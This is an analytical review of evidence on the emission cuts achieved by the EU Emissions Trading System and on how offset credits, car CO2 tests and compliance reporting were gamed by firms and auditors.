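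The financial crisis explains much of the fall in covered emissions after 2008, but it also hit unregulated plants, so it could inflate the market's estimated effect only if it hurt regulated plants more. When Bogachev and Venmans allowed for shocks to each sector in each year, their estimated cut for 2008–2023 fell from 22 per cent to 14 per cent, which suggests that events in particular industries account for part of the 22 per cent. But matching plants within the same sector gave a larger cut of 26 per cent, so there is no clear sign that the recession explains the rest. Bayer and Aklin's model also controls for GDP and lets the crisis affect each country differently.

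Closures are a more serious complication, because a plant that shuts down cuts its emissions without adopting new technology. Marchioro's *Carbon Permits, Plant Emissions and Industry Dynamics* studies French plants in the EU ETS, comparing those that lost more free allowances in 2013 with similar plants that lost fewer. The plants with larger losses cut their emissions more, but at least a third of the overall reduction came from plants leaving the scheme or companies moving production between their own plants. Plants with stricter allocations were at least 50 per cent more likely to leave. The plants most likely to shut down were those with emissions per unit of output furthest above the EU benchmark.

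The scheme is supposed to make the dirtiest plants less profitable, so some of these closures are part of how it works. Most studies that compare regulated and unregulated plants follow only those that stayed open, so closures cannot explain the cuts they found. But Marchioro's result means that not every avoided tonne came from a factory becoming cleaner. Whether a closure reduces global emissions depends on who makes the product afterwards.

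Emissions leak when production moves from a regulated plant to a foreign one. Colmer and colleagues found no sign of this in French records. Regulated firms did not import more materials or more carbon-intensive ones, and they did not buy more electricity in place of burning fuel. The value they added to their products did not fall either, as it probably would have if they had moved their dirtiest work elsewhere. Bayer and Aklin could not measure leakage directly, and describe their estimate as an upper limit on the global effect. They note that emissions from energy production, which is hard to move abroad, fell about as much as emissions from metals, minerals and chemicals.

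Leakage has been larger in some American schemes. *Does carbon pricing reduce emissions?* (Green, 2021) cites research finding that power stations in a group of north-eastern states cut emissions by 8.8 million tonnes a year under a regional carbon market, while emissions in the surrounding states rose by 4.5 million. Electricity crosses state lines easily, whereas the EU ETS includes most of the neighbours its members would buy power from.

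The European evidence on leakage is reassuring for the years up to 2012 but much less informative about the present. In those years manufacturers received most of their allowances free, and allowance prices never stayed above €30. Free allocation was meant to prevent leakage, so the absence of leakage then can't show what would happen if governments stopped giving allowances away.

### Two reviews of carbon pricing

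Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations*, combined the evidence on 21 carbon prices around the world, including taxes and cap-and-trade schemes. They screened 16,748 articles, partly with machine learning, and kept 80 that estimated a causal effect on emissions. From these they took 483 estimates and expressed each as the percentage difference between actual emissions and what emissions would have been without the carbon price.

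The average gap was 10.4 per cent. This is probably too high, because studies that find a clear effect are more likely to be published, and small studies often find one only when chance has exaggerated it. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues therefore recalculated the average using only the roughly 30 per cent of estimates that came from samples large enough to detect a realistic effect. The average fell to 6.8 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of 5.6 to 8.1. They also judged that 46 per cent of the studies had a medium or high risk of bias from their design, but leaving those out barely changed the average.

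The estimated cut in emissions from the EU ETS is 7.3 per cent before correction for publication bias, with a range of 4.0 to 10.5. The literature search ended in March 2022, so this figure mostly describes the scheme's first decade, when prices were low. It is a better guide to those years than any single study, but it is not enough to establish what happened in phase 4.

Green's review of 37 studies seems to contradict this, but it reports annual rates, which can't be compared directly with the total gaps that Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues report. Green concludes that carbon prices have generally cut emissions by 0 to 2 per cent a year, and the EU ETS by 0 to 1.5 per cent a year. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues call their results substantially larger than her "0% to –2%", but they leave out "per year".

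Suppose a scheme cuts emissions from 100 tonnes a year to 90 in its first year and holds them there for nine years. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues would measure this as a 10 per cent effect. Dividing that by nine gives 1.1 per cent a year, although emissions were 10 per cent lower in each of those years.

Bayer and Aklin estimated that the EU ETS cut emissions by 1.2 billion tonnes between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8 per cent of the EU's total emissions over that period. Green converted this into roughly 0.5 per cent a year, while noting that the estimate "cannot be readily averaged". Because the scheme covered only about half of EU emissions, the same 1.2 billion tonnes is about 7.5 per cent of covered emissions.

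Annual rates make more sense if the gap between emissions and the baseline widens over time. If emissions fall a further 1.5 percentage points below the baseline each year for nine years, the gap is 13.5 per cent at the end and 7.5 per cent on average. The top of Green's range for the EU ETS therefore nearly matches Bayer and Aklin's 7.5 per cent and the meta-analysis's 7.3 per cent. INET's *How big a difference does setting a carbon price make?*, a summary of research on 39 countries, reports that carbon pricing lowered the annual growth of emissions by roughly 1 to 2 per cent. If that continued for ten years, emissions would be about 10 to 18 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been.

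The lower end of Green's range still reflects a real disagreement, because some studies she reviewed found no reduction in emissions, mostly for phase 1. But her main objection is that the cuts are too small. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change says that global emissions must fall 45 per cent below their 2010 level by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C, and she argues that carbon prices mostly lead firms to switch fuels and use energy more efficiently. This objection is compatible with the EU ETS having cut emissions.

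### What a scheme without loopholes would have cut

All these studies estimate what would have happened without the EU ETS, but none can estimate the effect of a stricter version, because no comparable group of plants faced one.

The plants' measured emissions already include those covered by surplus allowances and Kyoto credits. The estimated cuts are therefore what remained in Europe after the gaming, and subtracting the worthless credits would count the same loss twice. However, studies of European plants would miss any extra pollution the credits caused abroad, as they may have done with HFC-23.

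Estimates of the early effect also leave out what firms did later with the allowances they saved. Firms could bank them for later use, so part of the effect may only have been to delay emissions, except where the EU has since cancelled the allowances.

Some evidence suggests that generous allocation weakened firms' response, although in theory it shouldn't, since firms count even a free allowance as a cost. Bogachev and Venmans describe a study by Olivier De Jonghe and colleagues, which found that after allowance prices rose sharply, firms with a below-average share of free allowances cut their emissions by 7 per cent more in 2017–2019 than firms with a more generous share. Marchioro found the same pattern among French plants. These results don't show how much lower total emissions would have been with less generous allocation, because an allowance that one firm doesn't need can be used by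 another.

From phase 2 to phase 4, the EU was closing loopholes, but the cap was also falling, the allowance price eventually rose and firms had more time to replace equipment. The growth in the effect over those phases therefore doesn't show by itself how much the loopholes had weakened the market. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues found larger effects in studies that covered longer periods, whichever scheme they looked at, so some of the growth would probably have happened without any reforms.

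## Which carbon metrics did gaming empty of meaning?

Offset credits lost far more of their meaning than the EU's allowances did. Most of the credits that Russia and Ukraine issued, and most of the forest and wind credits that researchers have examined, appear to represent cuts that never happened or would have happened anyway. The most notorious credits, for destroying a waste gas called HFC-23, kept more of their meaning than their reputation suggests. European car tests are a mixed case, because about a third of the improvement measured in the laboratory also occurred on the road.

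### HFC-23, a waste gas worth more than the product

Chemical plants produce HFC-23 as a by-product of HCFC-22, a refrigerant also used to make plastics such as Teflon. HFC-23 isn't toxic and has few buyers, so most plants in developing countries vented it. The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), the Kyoto Protocol's scheme for crediting emission cuts in developing countries, offered them credits for burning it. By July 2015 the CDM had issued 540 million credits to 19 such projects, about a third of its total (Munnings, Leard and Bento 2016, *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*).

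The Kyoto rules treated one tonne of HFC-23 as equal to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Burning a tonne of HFC-23 releases three or four tonnes of CO2 equivalent, so a plant that destroyed one tonne earned almost 11,700 credits. The UNFCCC secretariat's *Issues arising from the implementation of potential project activities* (2005) put the cost of destruction at $4,000 to $6,000 a tonne. At $10 a credit, the owner would collect about $117,000, or 20 to 29 times the cost. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* reports that credits peaked above €24 in 2008. At that price, the same tonne would have brought in about €280,000.

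A typical plant generated 29 kilograms of HFC-23 for each tonne of the refrigerant HCFC-22 it made, and the UNFCCC issued about 335 credits for destroying it. At $10 each, the credits were worth $3,175 after the cost of destruction, more than the $1,000 to $2,000 that the tonne of refrigerant sold for.

The CDM's board saw the danger early. In 2004 it suspended the crediting method and then limited it in three ways. Only existing plants could join. The output of the refrigerant HCFC-22 that counted towards credits could not exceed a plant's highest annual output between 2000 and 2004. The waste rate that counted, meaning the amount of HFC-23 generated per tonne of HCFC-22, could not exceed the plant's lowest annual rate in those years or 3 per cent, whichever was lower.

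A plant therefore gained nothing by exceeding the limits but lost money by staying below them. Suppose a plant makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year and has an HFC-23 limit of 3 per cent. If it runs at 3 per cent, it destroys 300 tonnes of HFC-23 and earns $33 million at $10 a credit, after paying $6,000 a tonne for destruction. If it cuts the rate to 1.1 per cent, it earns $12 million. The owner would lose $21 million a year, more than the plant's entire refrigerant sales. Even after China's 65 per cent tax on credit revenue from these projects, the cleaner plant would earn about $6.6 million less.

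### Did refrigerant plants make waste for the credits?

The plants' monitoring reports suggest that some operators aimed for the waste rate that earned the most credits. Carbon Market Watch analysed 163 of these reports in *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010). It found that waste rates had varied a good deal before the scheme, and that most plants then settled exactly at or just above the rate at which credits stopped growing. This clustering would be unlikely if operators were not aiming for that rate.

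Two plants, one in China and one in Mexico, provided a rough natural experiment. Each used up its annual quota of creditable output early, so for one monitoring period it could earn nothing by generating HFC-23. Both plants had kept their waste rates above the limit while credits were available, but during that period they cut them well below it, one to 1.1 per cent. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) also found that plants generated significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits.

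A third plant made a steady 15 to 20 tonnes of refrigerant a day until it reached its quota, then slowed down or stopped, and resumed on 1 May, the first day of the next crediting year. This suggests that its owner made at least some of the refrigerant to produce the waste.

The World Bank, which had invested in HFC-23 credits, defended the crediting method in a published Q&A. EIA (2010), another campaign group, complained that the Bank had dismissed all the evidence. In the CDM Executive Board's *Executive summary of Methodology Panel Report on HFC-23 Issues (AM0001)* (November 2010), the CDM's own experts accepted the allegations about particular plants but found that others behaved differently. They pointed out that a plant might stop after reaching its quota because that was a convenient time for annual maintenance. They also doubted that the credits had created much extra demand for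 refrigerant, which was growing quickly anyway.

However, the panel also found that 14 of the 19 plants had their highest output in the last year of the period that set their quotas. Rising demand could explain this, but the CDM had announced HFC-23 crediting in 2003, so managers also had time to inflate their quotas. The panel concluded that the method might overstate what plants would have emitted without credits, and recommended changing it.

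In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a reply to Schneider, Calel (2011) argued that the board would have issued bad credits even if it had known every baseline exactly. Suppose a new plant would emit 100,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year, or 5,000 with an incinerator, and is profitable only if its owner can sell credits. Without the plant, the owner would put the money into a business that emits 1,000 tonnes a year, so the board would prefer that he not build it. Once the plant is running, though, it will emit 100,000 tonnes if the board refuses credits and 5,000 if it grants them, so the board grants them. The owner foresees this and builds. His emissions are then 4,000 tonnes a year higher than without the CDM, and the buyers of his 95,000 credits may emit another 95,000 tonnes.

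Calel concluded that a board in this position cannot credibly threaten to refuse. The ban on new refrigerant plants prevented the simplest version of this problem, but the same reasoning applies when an owner decides whether to keep an old plant open.

### How many HFC-23 credits were real?

The evidence of gaming does not show how many credits were false. A baseline can be too high because managers inflated it, or too low because the rules froze it while production grew. If it is too low, the plant destroys some gas without earning credits for it. Munnings and colleagues tried to estimate both errors for 12 projects in China and Mexico, which accounted for about 84 per cent of the emissions the scheme covered. They started from each plant's emissions in 2002, before managers knew about the credits, and projected them to 2013 under three assumptions about growth.

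In the central case, the plants received credits for 41,527 tonnes of HFC-23. About 5,900 of those tonnes would not have existed without the scheme, so 86 per cent of the credits matched real cuts. The plants also destroyed about 5,900 tonnes without earning credits, which almost exactly offset the excess credits. Across all cases, the net effect ranged from 147 million tonnes of extra CO2 equivalent to a saving of 555 million, depending on the assumptions.

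The central projection is an expert's opinion about how a single plant might grow, and the starting point assumes that the waste rates of 2002 were a fair guide to later years. If plants would have moved towards a waste rate of 1.1 per cent anyway, more of the credits were false. But the most pessimistic projection assumes that plants would have begun installing incinerators in 2005 without any credits, and Munnings and colleagues knew of none that did. Later estimates raised the warming factor of HFC-23 from 11,700 to 14,800, so each tonne destroyed prevented about a quarter more warming than its credits recorded.

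The CDM was still an expensive way to destroy industrial gases. Öko-Institut's *Options for continuing GHG abatement from CDM and JI industrial gas projects* put the average cost of destroying HFC-23 and nitrous oxide at €0.47 per tonne of CO2 equivalent, and recommended regulation or emissions trading in the long term. New Zealand stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in December 2012, a few months before the EU did. The CDM lowered the creditable waste rate to 1 per cent, but the change did not apply to plants in the middle of a crediting period. Campaigners complained about this in PR Newswire's *Massive climate subsidies to super greenhouse gas industry to continue*.

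Regulation has since taken over. The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, requires ratifying countries to destroy HFC-23 from refrigerant plants as far as practicable. The amendment does not remove the problem of false reporting. Scientists measuring atmospheric HFC-23 found that global emissions reached a record in 2018, although reports from China and India implied a steep fall. Governments agreed in November 2025 to wind down the CDM.

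### Joint Implementation in Russia and Ukraine

Joint Implementation (JI), the Kyoto Protocol's other offset scheme, let countries with emissions targets sell credits to one another. They had issued almost 872 million by March 2015. In principle, false credits could do no harm, because each country held national allowances equal to its emissions budget and had to cancel one for every credit it issued. If Germany sold a credit for a cut that never happened, it would have one allowance fewer and would have to make the cut somewhere else.

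This safeguard failed in countries that had more allowances than they needed. Emissions in Russia and Ukraine had collapsed along with Soviet industry, but their Kyoto targets did not reflect the fall. A government with a large surplus could cancel a spare allowance without cutting emissions, so a false credit let its buyer emit an extra tonne with no matching cut elsewhere.

In *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) examined whether developers had a plausible case for needing the credits in a random sample of 60 projects. They checked the dates, the investment calculations, the obstacles each developer described and whether similar projects were already common. The case was not plausible for projects that had earned 73 per cent of the sample's credits, and it was questionable for projects that had earned another 12 per cent. Kollmuss and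 colleagues call these judgements, which are based on public documents, subjective, but the evidence from the dates is hard to dismiss.

The largest group of projects, with 26 per cent of all JI credits, claimed to prevent fires in Ukrainian coal waste heaps by removing the coal. Nearly all of them had been running for at least four years when Ukraine registered them in 2012. Their paperwork implied that together they supplied around 30 per cent of the country's coal. In Russia, 22 projects claimed credits for using gas that oil producers would otherwise have flared. Projects with almost 80 per cent of these credits had begun six to nine years before an auditor examined them. An owner who started a project six years before applying for credits probably didn't need them.

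About 95 per cent of JI credits came from countries with a large surplus of allowances. Three-quarters of the 872 million credits, less the 5 per cent from other countries, is about 620 million. Kollmuss and colleagues estimate that JI may have made global emissions about 600 million tonnes higher than if buyers had met their targets at home. The EU ETS took in most of the credits, so its later cancellation of surplus allowances should undo part of that increase.

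Joint Implementation (JI) credits for cutting nitrous oxide at fertiliser plants, mainly in the EU, were mostly sound. Kollmuss and colleagues gave high ratings to 97 per cent of Germany's JI credits and 70 per cent of Poland's, but had serious concerns about more than 80 per cent of those from Russia and Ukraine.

JI also produced the clearest case of plants making waste gas to earn credits. Three projects at two Russian chemical sites burned HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), an insulating gas for electrical equipment with a warming factor of 23,900. Two of the projects at first followed the CDM's limits on creditable waste, but dropped them in June 2011 and backdated the change to January 2010. The third never had limits. In a separate 2015 analysis, Schneider and Kollmuss found that waste generation rose to unprecedented levels from the second quarter of 2011, mainly because of higher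 waste rates rather than extra production. They estimated that 28 to 33 million of the credits were excess, or 66 to 79 per cent of those issued without limits.

The SF6 figures also conflicted with Russia's national inventory, which listed SF6 emissions for the whole country of 28 to 53 tonnes a year before the projects began. The two projects that covered SF6 claimed to prevent 93 to 199 tonnes a year.

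Auditors should have noticed, but one firm confirmed that the plants had already been destroying part of their HFC-23 before the projects, and another later confirmed that they had not. Bureau Veritas, which approved the later version, also accepted reports in which a plant burned more HFC-23 than it generated. In the random sample, 77 per cent of the projects that Bureau Veritas had approved made implausible claims, compared with 12 per cent of those approved by other auditors. Timing may explain some of the difference, since the firm's share of the work grew in the last years of the scheme, when Ukraine registered its coal projects. But developers chose and paid their auditors, and for 97 per cent of JI credits no international body checked the auditors' work.

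Michael Yulkin of Russia's Environmental Investment Centre rejected the findings, according to The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’*. Kollmuss did not allege fraud, saying "we can not prove the fraud, we can just point to the facts". Another response, in Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*, repeated a recommendation, first made to governments in 2011, to put all JI projects under international oversight. It can no longer be adopted, because JI credits depended on Kyoto allowances and the last Kyoto period ended in 2020.

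### Forest protection

Under the older rules of Verra, the American non-profit that certified most forest credits, each project's developer set the baseline. Developers usually chose a nearby reference region, measured past deforestation there and projected it onto the protected forest. They could choose the region, the years and the formula, among other things, and each choice could raise the number of credits without the developer lying.

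Thales West and colleagues tested the forecasts in a 2023 paper in *Science* that covered 26 projects in six countries in Africa, Asia and South America. They compared deforestation in each project with that in a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of unprotected areas whose deforestation had followed the same path as the project's before it started. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the rest had reduced it by much less than they claimed. For the 18 projects with enough published information, only 5.4 million of an expected 89 million credits, or 6 per cent, matched real reductions.

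Verra replied that the synthetic controls did not capture the local pressures on each forest. Edward Mitchard and colleagues similarly argued that the global satellite data were too inaccurate for the purpose and that many comparison areas were poor matches. These objections matter because a project in the path of a new road will look useless if its comparison areas have no road.

Alejandro Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues reached a more favourable result in 2022. They compared 40 projects with matched areas of forest and found that deforestation was 47 per cent lower inside the projects during their first five years. This doesn't contradict West's finding as directly as it seems to, because a project can reduce deforestation and still earn too many credits. Suppose people would have cleared 1 per cent of a forest each year, and the project halves that to 0.5 per cent. If the developer had forecast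 5 per cent, the project earns credits for 4.5 percentage points of avoided clearing when it prevented only 0.5, so about 11 per cent of the credits are real.

Verra replaced the old methods in 2023. Under the new method, Verra forecasts deforestation for a whole province or country and divides the total among projects by the risk each forest faces, so developers no longer choose their own forecasts. The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, which sets quality standards for credits, approved the new method in November 2024. The approval does not cover credits earned under the old methods.

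### Wind farms in India

Wind credits have a different problem. The turbines undoubtedly exist and displace electricity from coal, but investors might have built them without the credits. Developers made their case to the CDM with their own forecasts of costs and revenues, and they had a strong incentive to make their projects look unprofitable.

For *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (2025), Raphael Calel and colleagues collected data on 1,350 Indian wind farms, some with credits from the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) and some without. They reasoned that if an investor built a wind farm without credits, a credited one with better prospects would very probably have been built without them too. The credited projects that met this test had received at least 52 per cent of the credits that the CDM approved for Indian wind.

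That figure is a minimum, since some of the remaining projects may also have gone ahead without credits. The comparison can still be wrong if the uncredited wind farms had advantages missing from the data, such as a low-interest loan or an owner who needed the power. Even so, the CDM's rule-makers had seen Indian wind as a promising case, where credits could change what investors built.

In August 2024, the Integrity Council declined to give its quality label to credits issued under existing renewable energy methods, because the methods did not test additionality strictly enough. The decision covered about 236 million unused credits, nearly a third of the voluntary market, but companies can still buy them.

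### The share of credits that were real

Benedict Probst and colleagues combined evidence across project types in a 2024 *Nature Communications* paper, using 14 studies of 2,346 credited projects and 51 studies of similar activities that earned no credits. The credited projects had received almost a billion credits, about a fifth of all those issued up to then. The team estimated that less than 16 per cent of these credits represented real emissions cuts.

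The estimates vary widely by type of project.

| Type of credit | Study | Share judged real |
|---|---|---|
| HFC-23 (CDM) | Munnings and colleagues, central case | 86% |
| HFC-23 | Probst and colleagues | 68% |
| HFC-23 and SF6 in Russia, without limits | Schneider and Kollmuss | 21–34% |
| All Joint Implementation | Kollmuss and colleagues | 15% plausible, 12% questionable |
| Forest protection | West and colleagues | 6% |
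| Forest protection | Probst and colleagues | 25% |
| Wind power in India | Calel and colleagues | at most 48% |
| Wind power | Probst and colleagues | no significant cut found |
| Efficient cookstoves | Probst and colleagues | 11% |

These percentages do not all measure the same thing. The JI figure is a reviewer's opinion of the paperwork, while West's comes from comparing satellite images of forests. The 16 per cent average also depends on which projects researchers chose to study, and they may have chosen suspicious ones more often. Applying that average to the four-fifths of credits that the review did not cover would be a mistake.

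HFC-23 credits had the highest share of real cuts despite the gaming, because plants had no reason to burn the gas without credits. Wind credits had a low share despite little evidence of manipulation, because many investors wanted to build wind farms anyway. How blatantly people gamed a type of credit is therefore a poor guide to how much of its claimed reduction was false.

Under an emissions cap, every false credit a firm uses lets it emit a tonne that nobody has saved elsewhere. The harm is harder to establish in the voluntary market, where no law requires an airline or a technology company to cut its emissions. A worthless forest credit raises emissions there only if, without the credit, the buyer would have flown less, invested more in its own cuts or faced more pressure.

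### Car tests

The official CO2 figure for a European car comes from a laboratory test, in which a technician drives the car on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. From 2009, EU law set binding limits on the average figure for each manufacturer's new cars, with fines for exceeding them. Many countries also based car taxes on this figure, so both the maker and the buyer gained from a low one.

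Manufacturers had many lawful ways to lower a car's official CO2 figure, such as taping over the gaps between body panels, pumping up the tyres, testing the lightest version of a model and using the tolerances in the rules to round results down. These methods were separate from the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which software hid nitrogen oxide emissions.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, compared official CO2 figures for cars with fuel records from drivers. Cars emitted about 9 per cent more on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and 42 per cent more in 2016. Over the same period, the average official figure for new cars fell from about 170 grams of CO2 per kilometre to 118, a drop of 52 grams. Adjusted for the gap, road emissions fell from about 185 grams to 168, a drop of only about 17. Roughly two-thirds of the official improvement therefore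 did not occur on the road.

Gaming does not explain all of the missing progress. Some technologies, such as systems that switch off the engine when the car stops, save more fuel in the test than in traffic, and the test left air conditioning off. But the timing suggests that policy was a cause. Mathias Reynaert and James Sallee used fuel records from Dutch drivers in a 2021 paper, *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, and found that gaming increased sharply once governments attached more weight to the official figures. They also found that car buyers gained from it overall, at the climate's expense. Gaming was cheaper than better engineering, and manufacturers passed on enough of the saving in lower prices to outweigh what buyers spent on extra fuel.

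Between 2017 and 2018 the EU moved to a more realistic test, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicle Test Procedure (WLTP). The change soon gave manufacturers an incentive to overstate emissions instead of understating them, because the EU would calculate each manufacturer's later targets from its 2020 WLTP results, and higher results would make those targets easier to meet. In 2018 the European Commission reported signs that some manufacturers were inflating their results, and it tightened the rules.

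The gap is now smaller, but it has started to grow again. The ICCT found that in Germany, cars new in 2018 emitted about 8 per cent more than their WLTP figures, and cars new in 2022 emitted 14 per cent more. Since 2021 new cars have also had to record their fuel consumption, which gives regulators data from ordinary driving. The Commission's first report on these records, in 2024, put the gap at about 24 per cent for petrol cars and 18 per cent for diesels. This is larger than the ICCT's estimate, probably because the ICCT's data came from drivers who track their fuel use and so drive more economically.

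The gap is much larger for plug-in hybrids, which emitted about 3.5 times their official figure in the Commission's data. The test assumes that owners charge the battery and drive on electricity far more often than they do. The campaign group Transport & Environment calculated from later records that the ratio had risen to almost five for cars registered in 2023. In 2025 the EU began to lower the assumed share of electric driving for newly approved models, which will roughly double the official emissions of a typical plug-in hybrid without any change to the car.

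## Why did some carbon metrics survive gaming and others not?

Carbon metrics held up best when they counted something that had already happened, such as coal burned, and worst when they relied on a forecast of what would have happened otherwise. Their success also depended on who gained from a false number, whether outsiders could check it, whether the error let someone else emit more, and whether the rule-makers could correct it later.

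### Records and forecasts

A power plant, its coal supplier and the haulier all keep records of the plant's coal, so a manager who wants to hide half of it has to falsify documents that other people also hold. But if the developer of a forest project forecasts that farmers would otherwise have cleared 5 per cent of the trees each year, no document can prove the forecast wrong.

Phase 1 of the EU ETS used both forecasts and verified emissions. Governments relied on firms' forecasts to decide how many allowances to issue, and firms ended up with more than they needed, though some of the surplus came from real cuts and honest mistakes. Verified emissions determined how many allowances firms had to surrender, and they caused far less trouble. The same firms supplied both numbers to the same regulators, so differences between countries or industries can't explain the contrast.

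Metrics based on measurements are not always harder to game than those based on forecasts. Laboratories measured the CO2 from European cars directly, yet about two-thirds of the official improvement did not occur on the road, partly because manufacturers could choose favourable test conditions. HFC-23 credits depended on a forecast baseline, yet most of them matched real cuts, because plants had no reason to burn the gas without payment.

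### How much damage does a false number do?

An example with invented numbers shows how under-reporting at each plant affects total emissions. A government caps emissions at 95 million tonnes, and every plant reports only 95 tonnes for each 100 it emits. The plants emit 100 million tonnes but surrender only 95 million allowances, so 5 million tonnes, or 5 per cent of their emissions, go unreported.

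Hidden emissions are a larger share of the intended cut than of total emissions. If the plants would have emitted 110 million tonnes without the scheme, and the cap should have cut 15 million but cut only 10 million, the scheme still achieved two-thirds of the intended cut. Researchers who used the plants' own reports would also count the 5 million hidden tonnes as cuts. Colmer and colleagues largely avoided this problem in France by using records of fuel purchases.

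In the second example, a factory emits 100,000 tonnes a year and will keep doing so whatever happens. A developer registers an offset project there, claims that the factory would otherwise have emitted 150,000 tonnes, and earns 50,000 credits a year. Power companies under a cap buy the credits and emit 50,000 tonnes more than the cap alone would have allowed. After ten years, the project has added half a million tonnes to global emissions, although every meter reading was accurate.

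The number of credits is the baseline minus measured emissions, so any error in the baseline changes the number of credits by the same amount. Suppose a factory with a true baseline of 100,000 tonnes cuts its emissions by 10,000 tonnes, but the developer overstates the baseline by 5 per cent. The project then earns 15,000 credits, a third of them false. A 5 per cent error can therefore do about as much damage to an offset project as to a cap.

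Baseline errors, by contrast, are often much larger than 5 per cent. A plant can't hide more than it emits, and large underreporting would conflict with its fuel bills, but a baseline has no such limit. The credits also pass the error on to buyers who report their own emissions honestly, so inspecting those buyers doesn't reveal it.

Most crime in the EU ETS did not increase the number of tonnes that firms could emit, but one fraud could have. *Policing carbon markets* (Calel, Dechezleprêtre and Venmans, 2023) describes how, in 2010, the Hungarian government resold two million offset credits that Hungarian firms had already surrendered. The resale was legal as long as nobody brought the credits back into the EU ETS. A company set up two weeks earlier bought them at a discount, and after several quick sales they appeared on the French exchange BlueNext at full price. If firms had surrendered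 them again, each credit would have covered two tonnes.

### Who loses from a false credit?

In a carbon offset market, the developer and the buyer both gain from an inflated baseline, and an auditor paid by the developer has a reason to approve it. In a cap-and-trade market, when one firm under-reports its emissions, other firms get slightly less for their spare allowances, but each loses too little to bother investigating. In both markets, someone outside the trade has to challenge the false numbers.

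Under Joint Implementation (JI), Germany had a reason to guard against false credits, because each one used up an allowance that it needed. Russia and Ukraine had allowances to spare, and Kollmuss and colleagues judged Germany's credits far sounder than theirs. The countries also hosted different types of project, which may explain some of the difference.

Removing the incentive to cheat would not have fixed the credits for Indian wind farms, because even an honest official would have struggled to tell which farms investors would have built anyway.

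### Compliance without many fines

The EU ETS gave 31 national regulators the same rules to enforce, which allowed Calel, Dechezleprêtre and Venmans to compare their methods. In the 2025 version of the paper, Calel and colleagues report that 98.8 per cent of installations have complied since 2006, according to official data. A firm that surrenders too few allowances owes a fine for each missing tonne, €40 in phase 1 and €100 from 2008, and still has to make up the shortfall. The researchers estimate that regulators should have collected at least €13 billion in fines for the period after 2005, but could confirm only €2.1 billion.

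Some of the missing fines may be in unpublished records or tied up in court, and bankrupt firms can't pay. Regulators also chose to be lenient. French law gives a firm a month after a warning to hand over its allowances without penalty, and several regulators accepted late allowances or counted extra ones that firms had surrendered the year before. When Calel and colleagues apply the law strictly, average non-compliance rises from 1.2 to 4 per cent a year.

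Economists call this combination of high compliance and weak enforcement Harrington's paradox. Differences in the size and likelihood of fines explain only 12 per cent of the variation in compliance, and publicly naming offenders had no clear effect. Firms may have complied because it was cheap, since most had plenty of free allowances. If so, their record is weak evidence of how they will behave when allowances are scarce, and Calel and colleagues warn that regulators may need tougher methods as caps tighten.

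Compliance in this sense means surrendering enough allowances to cover reported emissions, so a firm that lies in its report can still count as compliant. Calel and colleagues looked for false reports using Benford's law, which says that in many large sets of figures about 30 per cent of the numbers begin with 1 and far fewer with 9. In the EU data, 29.5 per cent began with 1. Figures from firms that were short of allowances, and so had the most to gain from under-reporting, deviated more from the pattern.

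When the fine rose in 2008, departures from the pattern increased slightly among plants that emitted less than 50,000 tonnes a year and fell among larger ones. The rules let small plants use less precise measurements, so some may have begun to under-report to avoid the higher fine. The test can't identify who cheated, and the evidence is only suggestive. But a small plant has far fewer tonnes to hide than a power station, so strict measurement at the largest plants protects most of the total from under-reporting.

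### Does it matter who pays the auditor?

Firms in most EU countries choose and pay the auditors who verify their emissions. Seven national regulators had the power to appoint auditors themselves, but Calel and colleagues found no clear sign that reports were more accurate there. They found a significant difference only where regulators could inspect sites, and they caution against reading much into one positive result out of three.

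A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat provides stronger evidence, although it concerned air and water pollution, not carbon. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state pollution regulator on 473 industrial plants, mostly textile factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The law already required these plants to hire an auditor to measure their pollution three times a year.

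Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some of the plants that had kept the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate pollution, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Auditors had also reported 73 per cent of plants at between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, while the engineers found only 19 per cent in that range. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant. Some auditors had probably not taken the measurements at all. Refrigerant plants' waste rates bunched at the point where HFC-23 credits stopped growing, much as the auditors' readings bunched just under the particulate limit.

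For about half of the plants, chosen at random, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineers rechecked a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the engineers' results.

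Auditors at these plants were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant met a pollution limit. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once and reported more accurately under the new system, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of this came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of plants that met the limits barely changed. The estimate depends partly on a few very high readings in the comparison group and falls to 0.11 if the top 1 per cent of readings are capped, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

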